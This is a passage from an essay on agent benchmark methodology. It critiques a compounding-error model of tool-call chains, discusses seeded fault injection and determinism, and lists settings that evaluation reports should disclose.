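Retries also weaken the argument. With r attempts per step, Ding and Wang give the success rate of a k-step chain as [1 − (1 − δ)^r]^k. For eight steps at δ = 0.9, this formula gives 92% with just two attempts per step. Yet they write that such a chain would succeed less than half the time even with generous retries, and they promise to retract their position if deployed agents exceed 90% on such chains. The bound matters much more for silent errors, because the agent has no reason to retry.

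Ding and Wang propose a test on τ-bench in which a seeded program would replace some correct tool replies with plausible wrong ones, such as a price off by 5%. They would try five error rates, with at least 200 episodes for each combination of rate and agent type. Each rate would have its own seed, but using the same random number for a given call at every rate would be better, because any call that goes wrong at a low rate would also go wrong at higher ones. The test should also allow for failures that occur when no replies are replaced, since their formula predicts 100% success when δ = 1.

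Results from Bench2Robust fit the formula only loosely. Qwen3-4B's score fell from about 64% to 53.2% when 95% of calls were clean, and to 21.6% when 60% were. The first drop implies an effective chain of about 3.6 steps, but the second implies only 2.1. The limit on failures per episode and the agent's retries probably both contribute to the mismatch.

For benchmark designers, the main argument against determinism is that it rewards memorised plans, as the Brute algorithm showed on Atari games. The services that agents use today also have faults, and a benchmark without faults cannot test whether an agent recovers from them.

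Some of this disagreement comes from two meanings of the word. Ding and Wang's δ measures whether answers are correct, not whether every episode is the same. An environment that always gives the same wrong answer has δ = 0. A house where the key's room changes from one episode to the next can still have δ = 1, as long as the door opens when the agent turns the handle and the agent sees what is really inside. A seed also lets an evaluator repeat an episode that the agent still can't predict. Random starting states are therefore compatible with their proposal, and the real conflict is over random faults. Running the same tasks with and without seeded faults would show how much the faults reduce each agent's performance.

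### What a report should disclose

Small details of the set-up can shift a score as much as chance does. Anthropic gave agents up to five times the usual memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, and the score rose by 1.54 points. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about that size between runs on SWE-bench Verified. In *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluations*, Chlebus lists other settings that matter, such as the maximum number of tool calls and whether a cut-off answer counts as wrong or is left out. NVIDIA now publishes complete evaluation settings with its Nemotron 3 models.

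For an environment with hidden state and random outcomes, a useful report includes:

- **Random events:** the versions of the program and its random generator, the rule for selecting seeds, and the seeds or their hash. A later version of the software may turn the same seed into different events, so the event tape itself is worth publishing too.
- **Pairing:** whether agents shared seeds, how the program assigned random numbers to events, and the standard error of the paired differences.
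- **Models:** the exact version, provider, dates and sampling settings of the agent, the simulated user and any judge. For a model that the evaluators ran themselves, this includes the hardware, number format, batching and cache settings.
- **Services:** the date of each snapshot or recording, and what happened when an agent made an unrecorded request.
- **Limits and exclusions:** the limits on steps, tool calls, time and memory, and how the score treats crashed or cut-off episodes.
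- **Repetition:** the number of seeds, the number of runs per seed, and whether anybody repeated the exact runs or tested the conclusion on new seeds.
- **Transcripts:** every action, observation and grade, along with the hidden state at each step, released once the seeds are no longer in use.
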